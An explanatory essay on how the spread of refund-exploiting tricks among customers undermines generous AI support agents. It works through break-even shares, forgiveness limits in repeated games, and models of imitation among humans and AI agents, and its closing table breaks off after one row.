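# How the spread of exploit techniques among human users affects generous AI agents

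## How generosity can depend on the number of exploiters

A shop that uses an AI agent for customer support can let the agent refund small claims without asking for proof. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent returns the money. While nearly all the claims are true, this policy makes the shop money because it saves the cost of checking and keeps customers whom a request for photographs would have annoyed. Then some customers discover that the agent also refunds undamaged lamps, and they tell their friends. As false claims spread, the policy starts to lose money, even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

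Agents of this kind are already at work. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, describes customer-service agents that decide refunds, rebookings and billing disputes, and warns that a small fraction of users can obtain unauthorised concessions and shift the cost to others. A concession is anything of value that an agent grants on request, such as a discount, a refund, a credit or a free item. An exploit technique is a repeatable way of getting concessions the agent should have refused, which one user can pass to another. The worry that such techniques could ruin generous agents rests on a chain of four claims:

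1. Generosity pays only while exploiters stay below some share of users.
2. People do exploit generous machines.
3. Exploit techniques spread from user to user.
4. They spread faster than operators update their agents.

The worry is justified only if all four claims are true. If most people don't exploit a generous machine, the share of exploiters stays low. If techniques don't spread, only the few people who work one out for themselves can use it. If operators close each gap within hours, most people hear of a technique after it has stopped working. The claim about the share is nearly arithmetic, but the other three are about how people and companies behave, and they could be true for one kind of shop and false for another. No single study covers all four claims, so the following sections test them against different kinds of evidence.

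### The break-even share

Let v be what generosity is worth to the shop per honest user who makes a claim, and L what it costs per exploiter, both measured against a stricter policy that demands proof. If a share x of the claimants are exploiters, generosity earns (1 − x)v − xL per claimant on average. That is above zero as long as

x < v / (v + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the share of exploiters above which a generous policy costs the business more than it gains. With v = £2 and L = £50, it is 2/52, or 3.8%, about one claimant in 26. Out of 1,000 claimants, the shop gains £1,480 if 10 are exploiters (990 × £2, less 10 × £50) and loses £3,200 if 100 are.

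The break-even share is low because one false claim wipes out the gain from 25 honest ones, and it varies considerably with the assumptions. If a shop caps its refunds at £25, the share nearly doubles, to 7.4%. If each exploiter comes back five times, L is £250 and the share drops to 0.8%. If the stricter policy catches only 60% of false claims, the share rises to 6.3%, because generosity then costs just £30 more per exploiter than strictness does.

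Whether generosity pays depends on the proportion of exploiters, not their number. Biologists who study cheating make the same distinction. In *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics*, frequency dependence means that the growth of cheats depends on the proportion of cooperators in the population, and density dependence means that it depends on the number of cooperators. A retailer with a million claimants and 1% exploiters loses £500,000 to them and still comes out well ahead, though the person who reads the loss report may not think so.

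### Exploiting and bargaining

All of this assumes that someone can count the exploiters. Here, an exploiter is a user who obtains concessions that the agent would refuse if it knew the true facts, such as a customer who wins a concession by falsely claiming that a lamp arrived broken. The definition excludes a customer who gets a price match by truthfully saying that a rival sells the same lamp for £5 less, because the agent knew the facts when it agreed.

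Plenty of behaviour falls in between. One customer describes a scratch as serious damage. Another threatens to take her business elsewhere without meaning it, as shoppers have always done with human staff. A third tells no lies but talks the agent into a discount that its operator had ruled out. Zhang counts an attempt as successful when it moves the agent across a boundary in the operator's policy. That test catches the third customer but may well miss the false claim about the lamp, since the policy allows a refund for broken lamps and the agent applied it. The test by true facts would miss the discount unless the facts include the limits of the agent's own authority. They should, because an agent that applied those limits correctly would have refused.

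The line between exploitation and hard bargaining is still disputed. A customer can argue that a shop which puts an agent in charge of discounts has given it the power to grant them, and that people persuade human sales staff to lower prices every day without anyone calling it abuse. The shop can reply that the customer knew the agent was making a mistake. Both have a point, and the calculation depends on which view is adopted. Suppose that 1,000 claimants include 30 exploiters who cost £50 each and 50 hard bargainers who cost £5 each, and that the generous policy makes a profit of £90. An analyst who counts all 80 as abusers sees an abuse rate of 8%, more than twice the break-even share, and shuts down a policy that was still profitable.

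### The games and the strategies

The break-even sum takes the share of exploiters as given. Studying what might push that share up or down requires a model in which people choose whether to exploit. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses the standard payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

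The donation game is a simpler version that comes closer to a refund. A player who cooperates pays a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing. Two cooperators each earn b − c, two defectors earn 0, and a lone cooperator loses c while the partner gains b. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call the repeated game the most basic model of reciprocity. It fits a shop only loosely, since the customer gives back honesty and further custom, which are different in kind from a refund.

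If the players meet once, defection is the only stable outcome. Repetition changes this because what a player does in one round can affect what the partner does in later rounds. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) uses a fixed continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. With δ = 0.9, a pair meets for ten rounds on average.

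Common strategies for the repeated game include always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A generous tit-for-tat player does the same, but answers a defection with cooperation with probability q. This is one example of a generous strategy, meaning one in which a player sometimes cooperates with, or concedes to, a partner who has not earned it.

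Generous play is useful because people make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the pair can fall into what Toupo and colleagues describe as a vendetta, which occasional forgiveness ends. In the shop, the equivalent of an accidental defection is an honest customer who threw away the packaging and has no photograph.

However, defecting earns more than cooperating if players forgive too often. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, each player in a large population of generous tit-for-tat players earns b − c = 2 a round. A single always-defect player among them collects b in the first round and in a fraction q of later rounds, for an average of (1 − δ + δq)b a round. That average is 0.84 at q = 0.2, which is less than cooperators earn, but it rises to 2.19 at q = 0.7. Glynatsi and colleagues show that cooperating earns more when q < 1 − c/(δb),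 which is about 63% here.

Below the ceiling, generosity does fairly well in theory. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes the computer experiment with which the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made generous tit-for-tat famous. It began with equal shares of 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, and strategies that earned more became more common. For a long time the near-tit-for-tat strategy seemed to be winning, but then generous tit-for-tat overtook it and drove all the others extinct. Sigmund told the magazine Discover that he did not want to suggest this outcome was the usual one.

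In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) call a cooperative strategy generous if any departure from mutual cooperation lowers its user's payoff more than the opponent's. They found that these strategies do well in all but very small populations. Unlike an agent that refunds every claim from every stranger, their generous players punish defection, though only mildly, and play games that never end.

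### Frequency dependence

In all these models, a strategy's payoff changes with the share of others who follow each strategy. This is called frequency dependence, and here it works in two directions.

Exploiters gain most when victims are plentiful. In the model of Toupo and colleagues, where pairs meet for an unlimited number of rounds, an always-defect player earns 1 + 4z on average, where z is the share of always-cooperate players. While defectors are rare, everybody else earns about 3, so defectors do better than the others only when always-cooperate players make up more than half the population. A population of tit-for-tat players can drift towards this point. As long as nobody defects, keeping track of partners brings no reward, and if it lowers a player's payoff at all, always-cooperate players do slightly better and multiply. Defectors can then invade. With small random changes of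 strategy added, the model can cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back.

Conditional cooperators gain most when they are common. With the donation-game numbers used above (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9), a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 0.1 a round on average, because each partner cheats it once, and does worse than the defectors around it. Among other tit-for-tat players it earns 2 a round, while a lone defector would earn 0.3. Once either strategy is established, it can keep the other out. The tolerated share, which lies between these two extremes, is the largest share of exploiters at which a generous strategy still earns more than exploitation. It depends on how the players' earnings compare, so it need not be close to the break-even share in a shop's accounts.

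The idea comes from biology, and Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, trace it to Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of mathematical population genetics. Fisher's example was the sex ratio. Parents who produce the scarcer sex have an advantage, which fades as that sex becomes common. Wright saw that this kind of selection can leave a population worse off on average. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price brought in game theory, and in 1981 Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton applied the repeated prisoner's dilemma to cooperation between organisms, drawing on computer tournaments that tit-for-tat had won. Leimar and McNamara (2023), who tell this history in *Game theory in biology*, write that firm evidence of strict reciprocity in animals is rare and that it is not obvious that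 real organisms often play anything like the repeated game.

### One agent and many users

In a population game everyone meets everyone, so exploiters run into one another. According to *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, this is one thing that stops viral cheats from taking over. They do best when rare, because as they spread they increasingly meet other cheats, which have nothing for them to take. A support agent's situation differs from these models in a way that matters for the four claims. A shop's customers all play against the same agent and not against each other, so the thousandth false claim pays as well as the first.

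A change to the agent can stop the exploiters. Similarly, the cooperating form of vesicular stomatitis virus can evolve a new recognition sequence, so that its copying enzyme still copies the cooperator's genome but no longer copies the cheat's. For an AI agent, the operator has to make the change. The update lag is the time between an exploit technique coming into use and a change that stops it.

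The agent's memory also matters. An agent that pays every small claim and keeps no record is playing always-cooperate. If it checks a customer's past claims and pays doubtful ones only occasionally, it is closer to generous tit-for-tat, but the customer can escape that record by opening a new account. Leimar and McNamara point to models in which cheats do better when they can switch partners, because they can quickly exploit one after another. Long relationships protect generous players in theory, but customers can easily escape them in a shop that serves strangers.

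Most people will not discover an exploit technique alone, so exploiters become numerous mainly through social learning, which means adopting a behaviour because others use it or profit from it. In the models, a randomly chosen player looks at another player and copies that player's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other player earns. The imitation strength, β, sets how steeply this probability rises. At β = 0, the probability is 1/2 regardless of earnings.

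How much people cooperate can depend heavily on what they see of others' results. Glynatsi and colleagues compared players who knew each other's average earnings over all games with players who saw only the result of the latest round. When the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, the first group cooperated 98% of the time and the second 51%, since a single successful defection can look like a good strategy to someone who never sees the rounds in which it failed. A customer who hears that a friend got a free lamp is probably more like the second group.

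## Theory: how many exploiters a generous strategy can withstand

Mathematics can settle the first of the four claims, that generosity is worthwhile only below some share of exploiters, at least for a game with fixed rules. Models from evolutionary game theory show what that share is and how quickly it shrinks as a player forgives more, but they cannot show whether real customers cheat or how fast a trick spreads.

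### The tolerated share

In this model, a large population plays the donation game in random pairs, and after each round a pair plays again with probability δ. A share x of the players use generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a defection with probability q, and the rest always defect.

When a generous player meets an exploiter, the generous player cooperates in the first round and then in a fraction q of the later ones. The first round makes up 1 − δ of an average game, so the share of rounds in which the exploiter gets something for nothing is

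S = (1 − δ) + δq = 1 − δ(1 − q).

Each of those rounds costs the generous player c and earns the exploiter b. Two generous players earn b − c a round from each other, and two exploiters earn nothing. Average earnings per round are therefore

generous player: x(b − c) − (1 − x)cS

exploiter: xbS.

Collecting the terms in x shows that the generous player earns more if

x > cS / [(b − c)(1 − S)].

The tolerated share of exploiters is therefore 1 − cS / [(b − c)(1 − S)]. The table shows this share for b = 3 and c = 1, for pairs who meet on average ten times (δ = 0.9) or twice (δ = 0.5).

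| Chance of forgiving a defection (q) | Rounds in which the exploiter gains (S), δ = 0.9 | Tolerated share, δ = 0.9 | Tolerated share, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 94% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 71% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 39% | none |
| 0.6 | 64% | 11% | none |
| above 0.63 | over 67% | none | none |

When partners meet often, a generous strategy can forgive a little and still withstand a large share of exploiters. Raising the forgiveness rate q from 0 to 0.3 lowers that share by 23 points, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers it by another 60. Each extra pardon reduces the generous player's earnings and raises the exploiter's, which are the standard the generous player has to meet. When partners meet only twice on average, there is hardly any room for forgiveness.

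The tolerated share is a tipping point. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.3, a population that starts with 60% exploiters loses all of them, because the generous players earn more and multiply. If it starts with 75%, the generous players die out. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) gives the general formula for two strategies that each do best against their own kind. It calls the share that tit-for-tat players must exceed before they can replace defectors the "invasion barrier". In the worked example, the barrier for strict tit-for-tat is 5.6%, which corresponds to the 94% tolerated share of exploiters in the table.

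### How much forgiveness is too much

A player who defects once against a generous partner saves c now, but if there is another round, the partner withholds b with probability 1 − q. Cooperating is therefore better when δb(1 − q) exceeds c, which gives the earlier condition q < 1 − c/(δb) and the ceiling of 0.63. As δ, the chance of another round, approaches 1, the ceiling rises to 1 − c/b, the classic limit on generosity, which is two-thirds in this game.

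Research on this limit began with the problem of mistakes. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily rare mistakes drastically worsen the performance of tit-for-tat, and that a player can repair the damage with some unconditional generosity without becoming open to exploitation. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), a few mistakes reduce tit-for-tat players' earnings by a quarter, to what they would get by tossing a coin every round.

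For those payoffs the usual advice is to forgive one defection in three. The limit is this low because of players who cheat only occasionally. Someone who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round unless the partner forgives, so cheating once is worthwhile if q, the probability of forgiveness, exceeds one-third. Someone who always defects averages 1 + 4q points a round, which beats an honest player's score only if q exceeds one-half. A generous player who considers only constant defectors would therefore set the limit too high. In the donation game the two limits are the same.

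Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, worked out when a player can use an equalizer, a strategy that fixes a partner's earnings whatever the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat exactly at the limit is an equalizer. With b = 3 and c = 1, every partner earns 2 a round, whether honest, dishonest or erratic, so no partner gains by being honest. Their results also show that if the chance of another round is below c/b, here one-third, even a player who never forgives cannot make cooperation more profitable than constant defection.

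The political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments showed how quickly people can exploit a strategy they know to be lenient. Tit for Two Tats, a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first contest, in 1978. When someone entered it in the second, a year later, it finished 24th of 63. According to Discover, other contestants had submitted harsher programs that defected every other round and so never triggered its retaliation. Against Tit for Two Tats, such a program alternates between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4, while a cooperator would get 3. Tit for Two Tats itself averages 1.5. It would have held up well against programs that always defect, because it stops cooperating with them after two rounds. The share of exploiters a generous strategy can withstand therefore depends on the kind of exploiter, and the contestants designed this kind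 after they knew the rule.

### Strict players have to come first

Generous tit-for-tat eventually won in the simulation that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, but its success was less certain than that result suggests. They first ran the simulation on a laptop over Christmas with 100 randomly chosen strategies, and the forgiving ones won. Nowak then found that his homemade random number generator had been drawing some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. With a correct generator, the population ended up defecting every time. This went on for two weeks, until they tried making tit-for-tat about 1% of the starting population.

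With that dose, the exploiters dominate for about 100 generations by taking advantage of players who forgive too easily, and the tit-for-tat minority barely survives. Once those forgiving players are gone, the exploiters earn only 1 point a round from one another, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other, so tit-for-tat spreads and the exploiters die out. Sigmund compared the strict tit-for-tat players to a police force and said "it's good to have police but not to be police". By about generation 300, generous tit-for-tat has replaced them because it recovers from mistakes.

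The tolerated share explains why the order matters. If a game has no last round, the loss in the first round no longer counts and S equals q. With b = 3 and c = 1, near-strict players who forgive 1% of defections can earn more than the exploiters once they make up 0.5% of the population, while players who forgive one-third of defections must make up 25%. Therefore, only the stricter players can spread when they start out very rare.

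Nowak and Sigmund's result depends on a seed that they added by hand and on a fixed list of strategies. Sigmund expected that strategies with a longer memory would make the outcome uncertain again. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to launch a lenient agent into a market where exploiters are already common, because leniency succeeded in the model only where strict players had already cleared the exploiters out.

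### Cycles

Exploiters can return after they have died out. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models a finite population with three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. Universal defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only state in which anyone who switches strategy alone does worse. One would expect it to last in a very large population without chance events. But the finite population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and it could spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

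In a population of 100 defectors, a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage, according to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. With enough attempts, tit-for-tat eventually takes over. Unconditional cooperators, who never get caught in cycles of retaliation, then spread until there are enough of them for defectors to invade.

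In the worked game (δ = 0.9), a defector among tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earns more than they do once unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population. The limit is also 63% when every player forgives the same share of defections, because the defector's advantage depends on the population's average leniency, whether many players forgive sometimes or some always forgive.

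The length of the cooperative spells is more doubtful. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that two of the three strategies in the model are cooperative, which favours cooperation. They ran a similar model with 20 players and included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, such as cooperating once and then always defecting. The average level of cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. In an earlier study, *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) dropped the usual assumption that a player who changes strategy at random is equally likely to end up with any other. The alternatives they thought reasonable also produced less cooperation. The cycle itself looks solid, but the conclusion that cooperation prevails most of the time depends on which strategies the model includes.

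### Generous strategies that resist replacement

Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies do well, which seems to contradict the worry that exploiters will overwhelm generous agents. They built on a 2012 discovery by William Press and Freeman Dyson. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the last round can choose the chances of cooperating after each outcome so that the two players' long-run earnings lie on a straight line, whatever the partner does. The partner's play affects only where on the line the earnings fall. Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant".

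Some of these lines amount to extortion: both players earn nothing, or the extortioner earns more. Stewart and Plotkin looked at lines that pass through the point where both players earn the reward for mutual cooperation, b − c. On such a line

(b − c) − partner's earnings = χ × [(b − c) − own earnings],

where χ (the Greek letter chi) lies between 0 and 1 for a generous strategy. At χ = 1/2, each point that the partner loses by defecting costs the generous player two. As χ approaches 1, the two lose almost equally, as in tit-for-tat. At χ = 0 the partner loses nothing by defecting, which describes generous tit-for-tat at the classic limit.

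Stewart and Plotkin then asked which of these strategies are "evolutionarily robust". Suppose everyone in a population of N players uses one strategy and a single player switches to another. If the switch made no difference to earnings, the new strategy would still take over by luck with probability 1/N. The original strategy is robust if no new strategy has a higher probability than 1/N of taking over. They proved that a zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible new strategy only if it is generous and χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). This minimum is 0.58 for a population of 10 and 0.51 for 100, and it approaches 0.5 as the population grows.

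So the robust strategies are only somewhat generous. With b = 3 and c = 1, generous tit-for-tat meets the condition in a large population only if it forgives no more than two defections in seven, about 29%, compared with 67% under the classic limit. The condition is stricter because the most dangerous newcomer cheats the generous residents but cooperates with its own kind, so it does not do worse as its numbers grow.

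The proof gives less security than the word "robust" suggests. In a large population, a strategy counts as robust if residents earn at least as much as newcomers when newcomers make up one-third of the players. A robust strategy can still lose heavily to newcomers who arrive together and make up 40%. Robustness concerns the prospects of a single deviant, which could still take over by luck. The proof also assumes weak selection, meaning that differences in earnings only slightly affect who copies whom.

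Simulations support the proof under less restrictive assumptions. With b = 3 and c = 1, Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations that could evolve any strategy depending only on the last round, under much stronger selection. Except in very small populations, players spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Defecting strategies dominated in very small populations, where a player benefits from lowering one rival's payoff much more than in a large population.

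Generosity succeeds here because exploiting it earns less than cooperating. Against a player who forgives two defections in seven, someone who always defects earns 0.86 a round, while cooperators earn 2 a round from each other. The generous player loses 0.29 a round against a constant defector but seldom meets one, because few people copy a strategy that earns so little. Without repeated play and retaliation, the exploiter earns 3 a round, more than cooperators do, and the result reverses.

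### When checking costs something

So far the generous player finds out who is an exploiter by losing a round to one. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) considered people who can judge a partner's honesty before dealing. He started from the blush, which embarrasses a liar but can greatly help someone who needs other people's trust. If anyone could read such signs at no cost, honest people would deal only with each other and cheats would die out. If nobody could read them, cheats would earn more in every encounter and honesty would disappear.

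When reading the signs takes some effort, the population settles at a mixture. The donation game shows how. Let h be the share of honest people and k the cost of checking a partner. An honest person who checks finds another honest person and earns b − c − k. One who deals with whoever comes along earns hb − c on average. The two amounts are equal when

h = 1 − k/b.

With b = 3 and k = 0.3, the threshold is an honest share of 90%. Above it, checking isn't worth the effort, so nobody checks and the cheats multiply. Below it, honest people check, the cheats can deal only with each other, and their numbers fall. The population therefore settles at 10% cheats. If checking took twice as much effort, their share would double.

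This prediction is milder than the tipping points in the repeated games, because exploiters neither vanish nor take over, and honest people still trust each other most of the time. The mixture also suggests where the share of exploiters in a shop might settle. If the shop with a break-even share of 3.8% asked for proof whenever exploiters passed that share and relaxed its checks whenever they fell below it, and if customers cheated only while cheating worked, the share would hover around 3.8%. Exploiters would then cancel the whole gain from trusting people without becoming common.

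The model works only if the honest sign is hard to fake, as a blush is. A typed complaint about a broken lamp is easy to fake, so an agent that deals with customers by text would have to rely on other evidence, such as purchase records or photographs.

### What a deployed agent may lack

An agent that hands out refunds differs from the generous players in these models in one way that matters here: it may not know whom it is dealing with. Direct reciprocity requires players to recognise a returning partner (García and Traulsen, 2025). Suppose that a generous player with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.3 fails to recognise returning exploiters 40% of the time and treats each of these visits as a first meeting. The exploiter then gains in 62% of rounds instead of 37%, and the share of exploiters the player can tolerate drops from 71% to 18%. If the player fails to recognise them half the time, that share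 falls to zero. Customers can cause such failures by opening new accounts.

Retaliation in the donation game only means withholding the next favour, which a shop's agent could do by asking a customer it doubts for proof next time. But the agent needs permission to refuse. If its instructions require it to refund every claim under £50, then q = 1, the exploiter gains in every round, and the agent cannot withstand any exploiters, however good its memory is.

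A designer also cannot know in advance which strategies the agent will meet. García and Traulsen distinguish how cooperation arises among similar selfish agents from how to design one agent that can cooperate without being an easy target. They write that such an agent must cope with partners designed differently, while models of cooperation usually contain only a few types. The contestants who beat Tit for Two Tats already knew the rule and looked for a weakness in it, as some customers do with an AI agent.

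Finally, in the models, strategies spread or decline according to their payoff. Generous players who lose to exploiters become fewer, and those who do well are imitated. This keeps the surviving generosity within its limits without anyone having to calculate them. A deployed agent that loses money, however, does not become rarer or copy a stricter neighbour, so it keeps paying until its operator changes it.

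## Theory: users who copy one another and an agent that is updated late

The models so far predict which way a population will move by comparing what generous players and exploiters earn, but they don't predict how fast it will move. Speed also matters to a shop, because its operator needs time to notice a new trick and stop it. The speed depends on how readily people copy someone who is doing better than they are.

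### The imitation rule

In most models of social learning, a person who looks at another copies that person's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other person earns and β is the imitation strength. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed the formula from statistical physics, where it carries Enrico Fermi's name, and modellers now call it the Fermi rule. In the physics, β is the inverse of temperature. At high temperatures (β near 0) chance decides, and at low temperatures the difference in earnings does.

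If β is 0.02 per pound, a customer who hears that a friend got £5 out of a shop with a trick will copy the friend with probability 52.5%. The probability is 73% for £50 and 99.995% for £500. Modellers call the first case weak imitation and the last strong imitation. For example, *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) represents strong imitation with a strength of 10 and payoffs of about 1.

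The three customers have the same β, and only the size of the refund differs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) states the general rule that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. So a shop can move its customers from weak to strong imitation just by raising the amount its agent may refund.

People still copy one another often when imitation is weak. At β = 0 they copy half of the people they look at, including those who are doing worse, so a habit that loses money can still spread. The rule assumes that people know what others earn. García and Traulsen point out that studies of cooperation also typically assume that everyone learns in the same way. Real customers differ, and some would never file a false claim, however much their friends got.

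### Samaritan and Discriminatory agents

*Discriminatory or Samaritan*, a 2023 preprint by Booker, Miranda and colleagues, adds AI agents to a population of people who follow this rule. Everyone plays one-shot games with everyone else. The people copy one another, but the agents never change. Samaritan agents always cooperate. Discriminatory agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and the main analysis assumes that they always recognise which is which. In both the preprint and the peer-reviewed version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the main result is that Samaritan agents can produce more cooperation among people when imitation is weak, and Discriminatory agents produce more when it is strong.

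The earnings explain half of this. Let α be the share of agents in a large population that plays the donation game, and x the share of people who cooperate. Average earnings per game are

cooperator, with either kind of agent: (1 − α)xb + αb − c

defector among Discriminatory agents: (1 − α)xb

defector among Samaritan agents: (1 − α)xb + αb.

With Discriminatory agents, a cooperator earns αb − c more than a defector, where α is the agents' share of the population, so cooperating is better only if α is greater than c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of the population would have to be Discriminatory agents. With Samaritan agents, a defector earns c more than a cooperator whatever the agents' share of the population, because they give everyone the same benefit.

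Samaritan agents help cooperation in the model because people choose whom to copy from the whole population, including machines. The agents' effect on earnings alone would not help. A defector may copy a Samaritan agent even though it earns less than she does. Discriminatory agents have no such effect, because each one mirrors the person it meets, so she never sees a different strategy.

Booker and colleagues give formulas for how often a finite population cooperates in the long run. The table uses them to show how many agents it takes for 100 people to cooperate more than half the time when b = 3 and c = 1.

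| Imitation strength β | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less | Samaritan agents needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 3 | 52 |
| 1 | 27% | 59 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.7% | about 5,500 | 52 |

When imitation is weak, people copy a Samaritan agent almost as readily as a successful defector. Three Samaritan agents are enough because they never change, so there is always a cooperator to copy. When imitation is strong, people rarely copy someone who earns less, and 55 Samaritan agents would be needed for every person. The number of Discriminatory agents needed stays at 52 because they influence people only through earnings, and the strength of imitation, β, does not affect who earns more.

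In a very large population, the growth equation of Booker and colleagues implies that everyone ends up cooperating only if Samaritan agents make up more than 1 − e^(−βc) of the population. The preprint also prints a shorter formula for this threshold, which does not follow from its general formula. With c = 1, the threshold is 9.5% at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. Below the threshold, only some people cooperate, and their share rises with the share of agents. At β = 1, about 6.5% of people cooperate when Samaritan agents make up 10% of the population, and about 87% do when agents make up 60%.

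Zimmaro and colleagues also considered people who can tell humans and machines apart, and found more cooperation when these people disregard how well the machines are doing. This fits the mechanism, because someone who ignores a Samaritan agent's earnings copies it half the time, however little it earns.

A shop's agent cannot benefit from this, because customers have no refunds to grant and so cannot copy it. They can, however, copy one another's false claims. In the model, if people cannot copy the agents, cooperation dies out at any β above zero, however many Samaritan agents there are. The finding that unconditional helpers do well in slow-moving societies is therefore no reason to let a shop's agent refund everyone.

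The result for Discriminatory agents carries over better. Customers deal with the agent and not with each other, so α is in effect 1, and honesty is the better choice whenever b is greater than c. But this requires the agent to tell honest customers from exploiters. If it mistakes a share m of exploiters for honest customers and a share n of honest customers for exploiters, the reward for honesty falls from b to b(1 − m − n). With b = 3 and c = 1, cheating becomes the better choice once m + n exceeds two-thirds. Someone who invents a false claim is trying to raise m, and an operator who reacts by refusing more claims raises n.

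### Models with separate roles

In the model of Booker and colleagues, people and machines play the same role. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles, which makes its model more like a shop. It uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and a receiver accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Proposers offer either half or a tenth. Receivers accept either any offer or only half. Each role has 100 people, who copy only others in the same role, and the model adds AI agents to one group or the other.

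The generous agents in this model are AI proposers that always offer half. Under weak imitation, one of them was enough to make the human proposers fair, but it only partly affected the receivers. At the strongest imitation (β = 100), AI proposers changed nobody's behavior. A receiver who is always offered half gets the same amount whether or not she would accept less, so she has no reason to change. AI receivers that refuse low offers worked at every imitation strength, although 58 of them were needed at β = 100.

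Song and colleagues then tried AI proposers that predict what a receiver will accept and offer no more than that. Eight of these had the same effect as the 58 strict receivers, but the result depended more on the terms of the game. Fairness became the near-certain outcome in about half of the payoff settings and imitation strengths tested, compared with about 88% for the agents with fixed behaviour. This comparison favours the fixed agents, because the 88% comes from runs that could include strict AI receivers as well as generous AI proposers.

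The conclusion that strictness does more than generosity fits the earlier results on forgiveness, but the successful agent is an odd model for a shop. It pays more to people who would otherwise walk away, so customers learn to hold out for more. Lying is the main difficulty with refunds, but a receiver in the ultimatum game has no facts to lie about. The agents also always predict correctly, which Song and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

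The effect of cooperative bots also depends on who copies whom. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated people and highly cooperative bots. When everyone could meet everyone, the bots increased human cooperation if imitation was weak but could not prevent defection if it was very strong. When people dealt only with their eight nearest neighbours on a grid, the bots reduced cooperation if imitation was strong and players either always cooperated or always defected. Without bots, cooperators could survive in clusters by supporting each other. A defector beside a bot can keep earning from it, which probably makes defection look attractive to the neighbours.

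Experiments give some reason to doubt that people follow a machine's example. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated with AI agents as much as with other people only when the agents had a fair persona, not when they had a cooperative one. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) concede that agents with hard-coded behaviour are far less complex than current AI systems. They defend such models as a way to build intuition, which is about all the models offer here.

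### A race between spread and update

The imitation rule can also show how long an operator has. Suppose that users of an exploit technique gain g more than other customers, and that each customer compares herself with one other per round. If y is the share of exploiters, it grows by

y(1 − y) × tanh(βg/2)

per round. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) notes that the Fermi rule leads to an equation of this form. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, roughly equals βg/2 when that is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. This is logistic growth, which means that the odds of exploiting, y/(1 − y), increase at a constant rate r. The time until the break-even share is then

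t = (1/r) × ln(odds at break-even / odds at the start).

The following calculation is an original illustration that no published study has tested, and its growth rates are assumptions. It uses the shop from the beginning, which gains £2 from each honest claimant and loses £50 to each exploiter. The shop breaks even when 3.8% of claimants are exploiters, which means the odds of exploiters to honest claimants are 2/50, or 0.04. If 0.1% of claimants use the technique at the start, the odds have to increase 40-fold to reach that point, which takes 5.3 doublings. The table compares two growth rates for a shop with 1,000 claims a day and an update lag of 30 days.

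| Odds of exploiting double every | Time to reach 3.8% | Share of exploiters on day 30 | Gain or loss from generosity over the 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 11 days | 97% | loss of £468,000 |
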